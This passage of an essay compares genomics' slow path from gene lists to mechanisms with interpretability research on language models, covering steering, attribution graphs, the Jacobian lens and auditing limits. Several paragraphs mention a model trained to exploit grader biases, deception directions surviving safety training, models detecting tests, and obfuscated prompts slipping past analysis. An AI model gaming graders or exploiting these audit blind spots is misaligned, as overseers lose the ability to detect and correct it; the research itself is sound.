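Steering is a causal test, but most of the striking Sonnet examples involved setting a latent far beyond its normal range. A latent could make the model lie at that strength yet play no part in any lie the model tells without steering.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even modest changes to a model's activations can produce activations the model would never compute. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius *r* centered at the origin, and two of them lie at (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*). This point is *r*√2 from the center, so it lies outside the circle, even though each coordinate occurs in a normal activation. Grant and colleagues also found that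 several common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, move activations away from their normal distribution.

Changing a feature to test its effect can produce activations unlike those the model normally has. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. But an unusual activation can also trigger a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If that pathway leads to the expected answer, researchers will wrongly conclude that they have found the normal mechanism.

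Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this mistake. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then altered activations to change the models' choices between "he" and "she" or between singular and plural verbs, and checked whether each success depended on a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how unusual an activation is did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on one.

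Liu and Chen had more success by limiting later neurons to the range they show in ordinary runs and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well unless the hidden pathway kept every neuron within its usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their usual range, so the problem may be rare in practice. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task relied on such neurons when the researchers searched away from the directions the model normally uses.

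A steering experiment also needs a comparison with other directions of the same size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports this comparison for directions meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended direction scored 0.54, but three directions taken from other sources scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Without the comparison, the Qwen result would have looked like good evidence for the intended direction.

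Researchers can test what a latent does in normal use by setting it to zero when it is naturally active, as in the Kobe Bryant example, or by giving it a value it has on similar prompts. These tests can still produce unusual activations, and other components may compensate for the change. But the tests start from something the model actually did, so a clear effect is better evidence that the latent contributed to that behavior.

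### Where the comparison with DNA fails

Interpretability researchers can test causal roles far more easily than geneticists can. They can change one latent on one token and rerun the same prompt while keeping everything else in the model identical. Each test takes a single run, so Templeton and colleagues could test every latent that was active in their examples. The geneticists who deleted DNA from mice had to raise the animals and compare them with normal ones. ENCODE's researchers couldn't test the role of every active stretch of DNA, but auditors could plausibly test a large share of the latents in a dictionary.

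Researchers can change an activation exactly and still misinterpret the effect. A latent could cover only part of a feature, or several features together, and removing it would then not test exactly the intended feature. The result also applies only to the prompts that researchers try. For example, the California latent mattered when the question was about a capital but hardly at all when it was about a rival team.

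Geneticists also use evolutionary constraint as evidence, but interpretability researchers have no agreed counterpart. One candidate is whether a latent recurs when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring latents had more accurate labels. But recurrence depends partly on what an autoencoder learns easily, so it doesn't directly measure what the model needs.

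Another possible test of whether a direction does something in the model is whether it survives further training, but this test is weak. Survival is informative for DNA because mutations steadily scramble any sequence that selection doesn't protect, and training has no equally strong counterpart to mutation. Apart from weight decay, a common setting that gradually shrinks weights, training does little to change a direction that has no effect on the model's training loss. A direction for deception could therefore survive a long period of safety training because nothing in that training activated it.

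## How genomics got from gene lists to mechanisms

Geneticists have had a nearly complete list of human genes since the early 2000s. The list changed how they did research almost at once, but they have been much slower to explain what the genes do, and thousands are still unexplained.

### What the genome project promised

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate and early advocate of the project, imagined people holding up a compact disc of their DNA sequence and saying it was them. In June 2000 Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, predicted that doctors would be able to diagnose diseases genetically within ten years and that treatments would begin to arrive perhaps five years later.

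The number of genes was a surprise, since some estimates from before the project exceeded 100,000. According to *Identification of Small Open Reading Frame-encoded Proteins in the Human Genome* (2025), the draft sequences of 2001 had 26,000 to 31,000 protein-coding genes, and curators have since reduced the list to about 20,500. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about a thousand cells, has nearly as many, and a species of water flea has about 31,000. Most biologists now think that human complexity depends more on how cells use their genes than on how many they have. Cells switch genes on and off at different times and places, make several proteins from one gene, and combine those proteins in many ways, but a list of genes contains almost none of this information.

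The first lists also had little information about function. The two teams behind the 2001 drafts knew or could predict some function for about 40% and 58% of the genes, mostly as a single broad category, according to *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025). Feuermann and colleagues have raised the figure to about 82% by combining findings from more than 175,000 publications. Many of these findings come from related genes in other species, such as mice and yeast, so the researchers inferred when each function arose in a gene's family and whether the human gene probably inherited it. Roughly 3,700 human genes still have no assigned function.

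### A cell with 473 genes

The human genome is so large that some gaps are unsurprising. JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium built at the J. Craig Venter Institute in 2016, is a much simpler case. Its genome is smaller than that of any natural organism known to grow and divide on its own. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues) describes the goal as a cell so simple that the researchers could work out the function of every gene.

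The researchers started with a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, which has 901 genes. To find the dispensable ones, they used the literature and an experiment that disrupts genes at random by inserting short pieces of DNA. If cells survived with a gene disrupted, they counted that gene as nonessential. They removed 440 genes on this basis and built the reduced genome in eight segments, testing each with the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

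The researchers had counted some genes as nonessential even though cells without them grew very slowly. They repeated the experiment and let the altered cells multiply for more than 40 generations, so that faster-growing cells crowded out the slow ones. This time they classified 240 genes as essential, 432 as nonessential and 229 as quasi-essential, meaning cells can live without them but grow less well.

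The next design kept the quasi-essential genes. Each of its eight segments worked with the rest of the original genome, but a cell with all eight died. Two genes can do the same essential job, so a cell can survive losing either one but not both. Tests that disrupt one gene at a time make both look nonessential, so the researchers had deleted one from one segment and its partner from another. Progress Educational Trust reports that Craig Venter compared this to removing an engine from a jet. The plane still flies, so nobody discovers that it needs an engine until the second one is removed. Self-repair can mislead researchers in the same way when they remove parts of a language model one at a time.

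Hutchison and colleagues restored some genes, removed others, and ended up with a working cell that has 473 genes. It takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the original. Nearly all of its genes are needed for survival or healthy growth, at least in the nutrient-rich liquid it grows in. The researchers could not give a specific function for 149 of them, almost a third. They had a general idea of what 84 of these do, such as that a protein probably transports something across the cell membrane, without knowing what it transports, and they had no idea what the other 65 do.

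The number of unexplained genes has since fallen, though it depends on what counts as an explanation. JCVI later reported that 92 genes were still unexplained in JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version with 493 genes. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0*, estimate that about 15% of syn3.0's genes still have no known function. The team compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 proteins that had no informative description with those of known proteins. This produced leads for 16, which experiments still have to confirm.

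Some of the leads are puzzling. Several of the proteins resemble toxins and antitoxins that other bacteria use against viruses and other invaders, but syn3.0 grows where there are no invaders. Others look like enzymes that have lost the parts they need to work. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that some of these genes only seem essential because disrupting them also disturbs a neighboring gene, but they don't think this explains every case.

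Researchers have sometimes fixed the cell without understanding the genes they used. Syn3.0 often grows into long filaments and irregular shapes, so they added genes back to make syn3A, which divides more normally. BioWorld reports that seven genes were responsible for the improvement and that the functions of five were unknown.

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-dimensional simulation of syn3A's whole life cycle, including its metabolism, DNA copying, growth and division. Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days of computing (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). Over repeated runs, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The simulation also reproduced other measurements, such as how long RNA messages last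 and how many ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) the cell contains.

This is probably the closest biologists have come to predicting the behavior of a whole cell from its parts. But the team needed far more than a list of genes. They used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows, and repeatedly refined the simulation by comparing it with experiments. They also averaged over the movements of individual molecules instead of following every atom. The simulation got the timing right even though dozens of syn3A's genes remain unexplained, so a simulation can predict a cell's overall behavior well while leaving out some of its mechanisms.

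### Genes that few people study

Many genes remain unexplained partly because researchers prefer to study genes they already know something about. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, call the neglected genes the "unknome". They gave each gene a "knownness" score based on how many functions databases record for it and how reliable the evidence is. They also grouped related genes from different species, which produced 7,515 groups with at least one human gene. Over ten years, the share of groups with a score of 2 or less fell from 43% to 23%, but the genes that were already best known attracted the most new publications. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome reveals consistently high biases*, describe a strong and persistent imbalance in the annotation of human proteins.

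Rocha and colleagues suggest several causes. Funders and reviewers favor genes with a known link to disease, and laboratories may lack antibodies and other tools for studying obscure ones. Some genes may also matter only in conditions that laboratories don't reproduce.

Neglecting these genes would matter little if they were unimportant. To find out whether they are, Rocha and colleagues chose poorly understood genes that humans share with fruit flies and reduced the activity of each one in flies. At first, 162 of 358 genes seemed necessary for survival. Then other researchers discovered that some of the fly stocks carried the inserted DNA at a site where it caused serious defects by itself. After Rocha and colleagues discarded these stocks, 62 of the remaining 260 genes (24%) seemed necessary. Tests of the other 198 showed that some affect fertility, development, movement or resistance to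 stress.

Even the best-studied microbes have genes whose function is unknown. *PomBase in 2026* counts 616 of fission yeast's 5,058 protein-coding genes as having no known role. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* (2026) reports that about 34% of genes in the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* lack experimental evidence of function. These figures use different standards, so they don't show that yeast is better understood than *E. coli*.

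Progress on a neglected gene can be quick once researchers study it. *Affinage* (2026), which uses published papers to describe the mechanisms of human genes, gives the example of LENG8. A leading protein database had no entry for its function, but five papers in 2025 and 2026 showed that it helps cells destroy certain RNA molecules instead of sending them out of the nucleus.

### FTO and obesity

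Knowing what a gene normally does may not explain how a difference in DNA leads to disease. Researchers usually start with a genome-wide association study, which compares many people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions to find variants that are more common in people with a given trait. In 2007 such studies linked obesity to variants in a gene that became known as FTO, short for "fat mass and obesity-associated". The effect is large for a common variant. Compared with people who have two copies of the protective version, people with two copies of the higher-risk version have 1.7 times the odds of obesity and carry on average 3 kg more fat, according to *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* (2025).

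The association did not reveal which variant mattered or what it did. *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants* (2022) explains that the signal came from 89 variants that people tend to inherit together. All of them lie in introns, parts of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein. FTO was the obvious candidate because it contains the variants and was already known to affect body weight in mice. But *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* (2022) notes that researchers found no link between the variants and FTO's activity.

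In 2014, Marcelo Nobrega's group at the University of Chicago found that the DNA around the variants affects a different gene, IRX3, about half a million letters away. DNA folds into loops, so distant stretches can touch. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25% to 30% less than normal mice.

The following year Melina Claussnitzer, Manolis Kellis and colleagues proposed a more detailed mechanism. They compared the region with maps of DNA activity from 127 samples of human cells and tissues, and found a stretch of 12,800 letters that looked like a switch and is active in the precursors of fat cells. They traced its effect to one letter, a T in the protective version and a C in the higher-risk one. A protein called ARID5B can attach to the version with the T and keep IRX3 and its neighbor IRX5 less active. It attaches poorly to the version with the C, so both genes become more active, and more of the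 precursors develop into cells that store fat instead of cells that burn it to produce heat.

To test this, the team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the C to a T in fat-cell precursors from a person with the higher-risk version. IRX3 and IRX5 became less active, and heat production rose sevenfold. The region's sequence was available before 2007, but the experiments that connected it to obesity depended on contact maps, tissue atlases and precise gene editing, most of which came later.

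The explanation is still incomplete. *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* reports that the variant raises IRX3's activity only briefly, early in a fat cell's development. Researchers who looked at mature cells, or at the wrong kind of cell, could easily have missed it. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles exert lower thermogenic capacity* (2023) found that human fat cells with the higher-risk version burn less energy, which supports the 2015 account. But *IRX3 Overexpression Enhances Ucp1 Expression In Vivo* (2021) found that extra IRX3 increased the activity of a gene for heat production, whereas the simple account predicts a decrease. *Irx3 and Irx5* (2021) describes how the two genes also act in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite, so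 part of the effect could come from how much people eat.

### BCL11A and sickle cell disease

A second association from the same period led to a treatment. Sickle cell disease results from a one-letter mutation in a gene for adult hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Scientists had known the molecular cause since the 1950s, but this didn't give them an easy way to treat the disease. They also knew that babies with the mutation are healthy at first because they still make fetal hemoglobin, and that adults who continue to make a lot of it tend to have milder symptoms. A drug that turned fetal hemoglobin back on might help, but nobody knew what turned it off.

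In 2007 and 2008, association studies linked levels of fetal hemoglobin to variants in BCL11A, a gene known mainly for its role in white blood cells. By the end of 2008, Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and colleagues had reduced BCL11A's activity in human red-cell precursors and found that the cells made more fetal hemoglobin. In 2011, Orkin's group removed the gene from the red-cell precursors of mice with sickle cell disease, which largely corrected the disease.

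White blood cells and the developing brain also need BCL11A, so disabling it everywhere would be dangerous. In 2013 Daniel Bauer and colleagues found that the variants lie in a switch that controls BCL11A in red-cell precursors. Deleting the switch reduced the gene's activity in those cells but not in the white blood cells they tested. In 2015 the researchers used CRISPR to make cuts all along the switch and found a short stretch that was essential to its function.

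The treatment, Casgevy, cuts the switch in a patient's blood stem cells, which doctors then return to the patient after chemotherapy. UK regulators approved it in November 2023, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in December. In the trial that supported the US approval, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

| Step | FTO region | BCL11A |
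|---|---|---|
| Association | 2007 | 2007 and 2008 |
| Evidence for the gene it acts through | IRX3 in 2014, IRX5 in 2015 | BCL11A in 2008 |
| Switch and cell type | Proposed in 2015, still debated | 2013 |
| Test by gene editing | 2015 | 2013 and 2015 |
| Approved treatment | None | 2023 |

BCL11A was easier partly because the variants were inside the gene they affected, and partly because researchers knew to study red-cell precursors. For obesity, they had to consider both the brain and several kinds of fat cell. The association between the gene SORT1 and LDL cholesterol was similar to the BCL11A case, because the liver was an obvious place to look. *Approaches for establishing the function of regulatory genetic variants involved in disease* (2014) describes how Kiran Musunuru and colleagues had traced that association to a single DNA letter by 2010.

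Most of the delay between the BCL11A association and the treatment came after researchers had identified the right gene. They still needed a way to change it only in the right cells, and then had to run clinical trials. They didn't need to know the complete mechanism. Casgevy's developers had already designed the treatment by 2018, when two groups showed exactly where the BCL11A protein attaches to turn off the fetal hemoglobin genes.

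### Variants of uncertain significance

Genetic tests often find variants that nobody can interpret. A laboratory can read every letter of BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and still not know whether a patient's variant is harmful. Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic. The middle class, "variant of uncertain significance", is for those without enough evidence either way, and guidelines advise doctors not to base treatment on them. An auditor with a complete feature catalog could likewise find an unusual feature without knowing whether it makes the model dangerous.

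ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects these classifications from laboratories around the world. By its 2025 update, it had more than three million variants from over 2,800 organizations, and roughly half of the variants were of uncertain significance. In a 2023 study by Elaine Chen and colleagues of about 1.7 million people tested for hereditary disease, 41% had at least one uncertain variant, and almost a third had uncertain variants and no clearer finding. When laboratories later reclassified such variants, they classified about 80% as benign or probably benign. Most uncertain variants are therefore likely to be harmless, but a particular patient still can't know whether theirs is.

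For some genes, researchers can resolve the uncertainty by testing many variants at once. In 2018 Greg Findlay, Jay Shendure and colleagues made nearly 4,000 one-letter changes to BRCA1 in human cells that die without a working copy of the gene, then recorded which cells survived. The results closely matched the known classifications, so doctors can use them as evidence about variants that no one has seen in a patient. The experiment shows which changes stop BRCA1 from working, but often not why. The method also requires a simple test that is a good guide to disease risk, as cell survival is for BRCA1, and many genes have no such test.

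### What the lists made possible

The lists were still worth making. Association studies have now linked more than 1,100 places in the genome to body mass index alone, which would have been impossible without a reference sequence. Claussnitzer's team used maps of DNA activity to choose a cell type for their experiments. Researchers looking for what controls fetal hemoglobin would probably not have guessed BCL11A if they had considered only familiar candidates.

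A list of genes also lets researchers test them all in the same way. In 2022 Joseph Replogle, Jonathan Weissman and colleagues reduced the activity of nearly 10,000 human genes, one at a time, and measured how other genes responded in more than 2.5 million cells. Genes that work together tend to cause similar changes when suppressed. From these similarities, the team found that a little-known gene, C7orf26, belongs to a group whose proteins help process RNA. The neglect of obscure genes matters less in experiments like this because researchers don't have to choose just a few genes to study.

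But a list can direct attention away from what it leaves out. *Identification of Small Open Reading Frame-encoded Proteins in the Human Genome* points out that companies design antibodies and other research tools for the genes on the standard list, so researchers are less likely to investigate a gene that isn't on it. Many very short genes may have gone unnoticed for this reason.

### AlphaGenome and prediction without explanation

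Geneticists can increasingly predict what a variant will do without first working out its mechanism. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome in June 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. It is a neural network that takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including how active genes are, where proteins attach and which stretches of DNA touch each other. To assess a variant, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the change and compare the predictions. In the 2025 version of the paper, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests of variant effects. Its training data included measurements from ENCODE, whose maps could not establish function on their own but now help predict it.

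The predictions can also suggest mechanisms. In some leukemias, mutations activate a cancer gene called TAL1 by creating a new place for a protein to attach. AlphaGenome predicted this activation. When the researchers changed the surrounding DNA letters one at a time in the model's input, the results pointed to the same attachment site that earlier experiments had found.

The obesity variants would be a harder test. DeepMind says AlphaGenome still has difficulty with switches more than 100,000 letters from the gene they control, and IRX3 is about 500,000 letters from the obesity variants. The network is also limited to the kinds of cells in its training data, which may not include the brief stage when the FTO variant acts. Even a correct prediction that IRX3 becomes more active would not show whether people gain weight because they eat more or because their fat cells burn less energy. Clinical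 guidelines accordingly require laboratories to combine a computer prediction with other evidence before calling an uncertain variant harmful or benign.

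## From features to mechanisms in language models

Researchers with a catalog of a language model's features would still need to find out which features influence which others, how strongly, and on what inputs before they could explain what the model does or predict what it will do next. Geneticists with a list of genes similarly had to find out which genes act on which others, and in what kinds of cell.

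A list of every interaction between features would be unusable. Ten million features form about fifty trillion pairs, and most of those pairs don't matter on any given input. The model's weights give a fixed number for how strongly one feature would push another up or down, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the largest numbers are only interference between features that share the same space. Two features can have a strong connection that never affects anything because they never occur in the same text. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games led to features with no clear relation to games.

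Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic got a more sensible list by favoring pairs of features that are often active together. But this method misses some important links, because a feature that always shuts another off will never be active alongside it. They therefore mostly study one prompt at a time.

### How an attribution graph works

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the model's computation, unlike a sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLP blocks will add at that layer and all later ones. Researchers label its units, called latents, much as they label an autoencoder's. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

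Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is easier to interpret but only approximates the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts, in a sample that excluded the most predictable cases. To study a particular prompt, researchers add error nodes, which contain the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoder's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token draws from earlier ones. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

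Fixing the attention patterns, along with a rescaling step called normalization, also simplifies the arithmetic. The input to each latent becomes a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution = activity of the earlier latent × strength of the connection on this prompt

In an example with invented numbers, a "say Austin" latent receives input from a "Texas" latent with an activity of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, and from a "say a capital" latent with an activity of 3 and a connection strength of 0.4. An error node contributes another 0.8. The total input is 2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4, so half comes from "Texas" and a fifth comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

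An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the model's answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Researchers then group similar latents by hand, because the automatic methods Ameisen and colleagues tried could not produce all the groupings they needed.

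A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, change a group of latents in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activity, and check whether other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts. Part of this check can't fail, because the procedure holds some layers at values that guarantee agreement with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

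### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Haiku's answer when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate "say a capital" latents. "Texas" and "say a capital" together then lead to "say Austin". Arora and colleagues later traced the same question through the neurons of a Llama model.

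The interventions largely fit this account. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and suppressing "capital" did the opposite. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" latents with the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than removing "Texas", because the account predicted a specific new answer.

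The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. Removing one route may therefore show little about what it does, as with the paired genes in the minimal cell.

Parallel routes can also mislead an auditor who looks only at which latents are active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in automated graders, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". Latents for the graders' biases were active and contributed to the answer, since suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But most of the influence came from ordinary cooking latents, such as ones for herbs, that training had apparently connected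 directly to the word "chocolate".

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a more exact test because researchers can measure a latent's activation on every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activations of Haiku's latents on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and traced in detail how the model answers 36 + 59.

Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which in turn activates latents for sums ending in 5. Meanwhile, less precise latents estimate the sum at about 92. Together, these two results give 95.

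When the researchers suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 plus 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The account correctly describes which digit will change, but it isn't precise enough to predict the new digit reliably.

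The full plots also exposed labeling mistakes. From text examples alone, the researchers had labeled one latent "sums ending in 5", but the plots showed that it represented "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They point out that such mistakes are probably much more common for subjects like refusal, where nobody can plot every case.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one of the best-known cases, Haiku was writing a rhyming couplet and activated latents for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before starting the second line. Changing those latents changed how the line ended. The researchers found planned words like this in only about half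 of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked latents for the words.

When the method works, an experienced researcher usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. If the one-quarter success rate held, an auditor who traced 1,000 prompts would understand about 250, and those alone would take 250 to 500 hours. Anthropic notes that these prompts are only tens of words long, while modern models write chains of reasoning thousands of words long.

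The low success rate also limits what an auditor can conclude from finding no problem. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss the computation that matters for safety. Finding no problem would therefore justify only "a very modest update" toward thinking the model is safe.

### What the graphs leave out

The biggest omission is attention. The graphs show what information moves from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

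On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that Haiku chose B because a latent marked B as the answer, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases where this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". It could be a serious problem for audits, since a model that checks its instructions for signs of a test would presumably use attention to do so.

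Error nodes can also hide the important steps. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters and spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could see latents related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text like this, which a transcoder is likely to handle badly.

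The graphs also show only active latents, although an inactive one can be just as important. Haiku's latents for being unable to answer a question are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about a person whose name it recognizes, researchers have to notice that these latents are off. Researchers found the latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to suspect what was missing before they could make that comparison.

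Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the effects of changes. They ranked pairs of latents by the influence the graph predicted and by the effect of removing the earlier latent, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The replacement model and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but their responses diverged considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, so expanding a catalog doesn't necessarily improve the account of how its entries interact.

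### Automating the analysis

Since 2025, researchers have tried to reduce the manual work. Anthropic announced a public version of the method for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) both address how to interpret the finished graphs.

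*ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automates the whole process. The system traces the graph and records what influences each component and what the component influences. It then sorts the components into 64 groups, and a language model describes each group's inputs and effects. *ADAG* tests the system on questions about state capitals, for which researchers had already worked out the mechanism by hand. Their work makes it possible to check the system's descriptions, but recovering a known mechanism is easier than finding one nobody has suspected.

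### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps without training a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the lens finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes to the activation would affect the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for that layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

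scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging over many prompts separates the general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's use in one text.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one point in the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In another test, the model had to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

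The lens can read only a small part of an activation, never more than 10% of the variance, but that part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into a part the lens could read and a remainder, then tried to change the model's answer with each part. The readable part put the new answer among the model's top five choices in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

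The lens's omissions matter just as much for audits. When Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a story in the past tense, "past" didn't appear in the lens. It did appear when the model had to answer a question about when the story took place. A model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show, and harmful behavior could depend on such information. The basic lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

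In October 2026 Anthropic reported preliminary results for an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text give very noisy results, which distort the average. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and combines the tables with weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Both versions can show that a model reached "nine" before "seven", but researchers still have to trace the computation to find out how the model calculated either number.

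### A chip with no missing parts

Even a complete list of a system's parts and connections may not be enough to understand it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the 1970s chip used in the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, which produced a simulation accurate enough to run games such as Donkey Kong.

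Computer scientists already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and small stores of data called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods would lead to this explanation.

They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors perform general operations, such as adding, that the other games happened not to need in the same way, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Another analysis sorted transistors into types by their connections,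 although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The methods found some real structure, including the chip's clock signal, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the work divided neuroscientists at a workshop, where some said they had had the same idea and others called it an attack on a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that compensate for damage, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip also runs software separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and said that neuroscientists can link functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

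The objection about software also matters for language models. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so nobody could have found them by studying transistors alone. A language model's learned procedures are in its weights, so interpretability researchers are at least studying the part of the system that contains them. But models also have components that compensate for each other, and nobody designed their circuits, so researchers have no diagram to check an explanation against.

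Jonas and Kording also accept that their choice of games made the task harder. If the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, disabling transistors might have been more informative. Ameisen and colleagues similarly limited Haiku to two-digit sums, which produced one of their clearest explanations. The chip study is good evidence that a complete list and standard analyses aren't enough, but it doesn't show that better experiments would fail. The list was still useful, since the simulation depended on it.

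*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing a part in such experiments can show that it matters, but researchers also have to find out what operation it performs and how that operation depends on others. The paper gives the example of mice preparing a movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Evidently, either side can maintain the plan and restore it on the other, which the researchers learned only by comparing the two experiments. A feature catalog could help researchers make such comparisons in language models by suggesting which of the trillions of possible combinations to test.

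### Will models take as long as genomes?

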